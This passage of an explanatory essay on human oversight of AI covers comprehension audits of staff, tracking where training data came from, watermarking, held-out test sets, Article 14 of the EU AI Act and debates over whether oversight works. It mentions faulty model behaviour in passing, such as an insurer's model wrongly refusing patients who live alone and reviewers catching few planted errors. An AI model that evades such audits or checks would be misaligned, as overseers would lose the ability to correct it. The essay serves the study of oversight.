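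The audits are meant to detect a general loss of understanding, so they need not cover everything. If teams would fail on a quarter of their contributions, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If they would fail on only 5%, the same chance requires 90 audits, so Bodkin and colleagues propose that auditors also look for warning signs, such as people spending less time inspecting an agent's output.

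No company has tried comprehension audits. The proposed pilot would cover 22 contributions over three months and take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time. A large AI company can easily afford that, but it would find it harder to recruit outsiders who know enough about training advanced models. A paused release could also cost far more than the audits. The pilot would leave out the binding pause, so it could not show whether a company would accept one.

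Staff might try to cram before the meeting. To limit this, Bodkin and colleagues propose giving them little notice, looking for records from the time of the approval, and requiring people to say if they learned an answer later. Cramming would do some good, because the team would end up understanding the work, but it would make the audit results misleading about the unaudited contributions.

Auditors may have reasons to be lenient. Internal auditors answer to managers who want to release a model, and external auditors may depend on the company for money or access. The strongest safeguard Bodkin and colleagues propose is a law requiring audits by outside auditors the company does not choose. OpenAI and Anthropic have committed to giving independent evaluators access similar to an employee's, but neither has agreed to have them test what staff understand.

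The audits could also turn engineers into scapegoats for a company that gives them more AI output than they can read. Bodkin and colleagues would hold the team responsible as a group and bar audit results from affecting performance reviews. That would protect people from formal punishment, but a team whose failed audit delays a major release will still feel pressure from colleagues. The rule that the whole organisation must fix repeated failures probably protects engineers better, because it gives managers a reason to reduce the workload.

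Passing an audit would not prove that the work is right, because the grading rules explicitly do not count errors of scientific judgement as failures of understanding. Researchers could explain every detail of ten safety studies and pass, even if all ten depended on the same mistaken theory. The audits would be better at catching faults like the one that exposed models' reasoning to Anthropic's reward code.

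### Keeping known faults out of the next model

If a fault gets past reviewers and auditors, a developer can still try to keep it out of later models, but it has to know where its training examples came from. For each example, it could record which model version wrote it, who checked it and whether anyone changed it. If the insurer learned in June that since January its model had been refusing patients who live alone, it could use these records to find the affected decisions and leave them out of the training data. The records would also help with traits that pass from one model to another through unrelated data.

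Existing records about datasets are often poor. In 2023 Shayne Longpre and colleagues examined more than 1,800 public datasets for fine-tuning and found that popular hosting sites omitted the licence for over 70% of them. A missing licence is not the same as a missing author, but it suggests that developers often know little about the history of the data they download.

Watermarks could help identify machine-written text from the web. Google's SynthID slightly changes a model's choice of words in a pattern that a program can detect later. Google DeepMind reported in 2024 that it had tried this on about 20 million Gemini responses and that users did not rate them noticeably lower. But thorough rewriting or translation weakens the pattern, and many models do not use a watermark.

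Developers should also hold back a set of human-checked examples, never train on it, and test every new model against it. This is standard practice in machine learning, but people make mistakes when checking the examples too. Curtis Northcutt and colleagues found in 2021 that an average of at least 3.3% of the labels in ten widely used test sets were wrong. If 3% of the insurer's reference decisions were wrong, a model with a true error rate of 2% would appear wrong about 5% of the time. A model that had learned the nurses' mistakes would look better than it was. Having two nurses judge each file separately would remove some of these errors.

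The set also has to include enough people from small groups. A random selection of 1,000 files would contain only about 25 patients who live alone, and the insurer would have to report their results separately to see a problem. The insurer would also need to replace old files when its coverage rules change, and keep some files in the set to compare one generation of models with the next.

When a developer finds a serious fault in a model, it should stop using that model's output for training until it knows which examples are safe. The ban would also have to cover the model's scores and preference judgements. This proposal is common sense but untested, and it can't help until someone finds the fault. OpenAI's removal of creature words, for example, came too late for GPT-5.5.

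### What the law asks of overseers

Companies have adopted few of these measures voluntarily, and the law does not yet require most of them. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. Developers must design these systems so that human overseers can understand what the system can and cannot do, notice malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, reject or reverse an output, and stop the system. Under a separate article, organisations that use these systems must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

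These duties were due to start for most high-risk uses in August 2026, but changes to the Act that year postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI that is part of a regulated product. Article 14 does not set a minimum detection rate, and Bodkin and colleagues point out that it does not specify how much overseers have to understand. A company could therefore give its staff a stop button and a training course without measuring how many errors they catch.

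Since 2011, American regulators have given banks more detailed guidance on checking their models. They asked that informed people who did not build a model review it critically, and that these reviewers have enough influence to get it changed. The regulators revised the guidance in 2026, but Bodkin and colleagues quote a passage that excludes generative and agentic AI as "not within the scope of this guidance" because they are new and changing rapidly. A bank therefore has specific guidance for a traditional credit-scoring model but not for a language model that summarises the same applicant's file. Rules written for statistical models might fit language models badly, and banks still have a general duty to manage their risks, but each bank must decide for itself what counts as adequate checking of these systems.

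Ben Green argued in 2022 that requiring human oversight can do harm. Green compared 41 policies on governments' use of algorithms with research on how people work with such tools, which suggested that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them. Green concluded that the policies make faulty systems look acceptable and let agencies and vendors blame the person overseeing the system when something goes wrong. Green proposed that, before adopting an algorithm, an agency should justify using one at all, present evidence that people can oversee it, and get approval after public review.

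Most replies accept that naming an overseer is not enough. Sarah Sterz and colleagues argued in 2024 that oversight can work if the overseer has real power over the system, understands it, is in a fit state to act and has the right intentions. The legal scholar Johann Laux proposed rules that assume overseers may be incompetent or biased, such as making them justify their decisions and limiting their terms. Gaube and colleagues, who include Laux, would divide the work among people in different roles. A radiologist might correct one report, a developer might watch for quality drift across thousands, and a compliance officer might order retraining if patients' reports reveal a problem.

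These proposals answer Green's criticism only if an organisation can show that its arrangement works. Before adopting a system, it could plant errors and publish the share that reviewers catch. If they caught only 13.6%, as the testers in Anthropic's experiment did, the organisation could not honestly present their approval as protection. It would still need people with the authority to reverse decisions, because a patient who appeals can tell them what is missing from the file.
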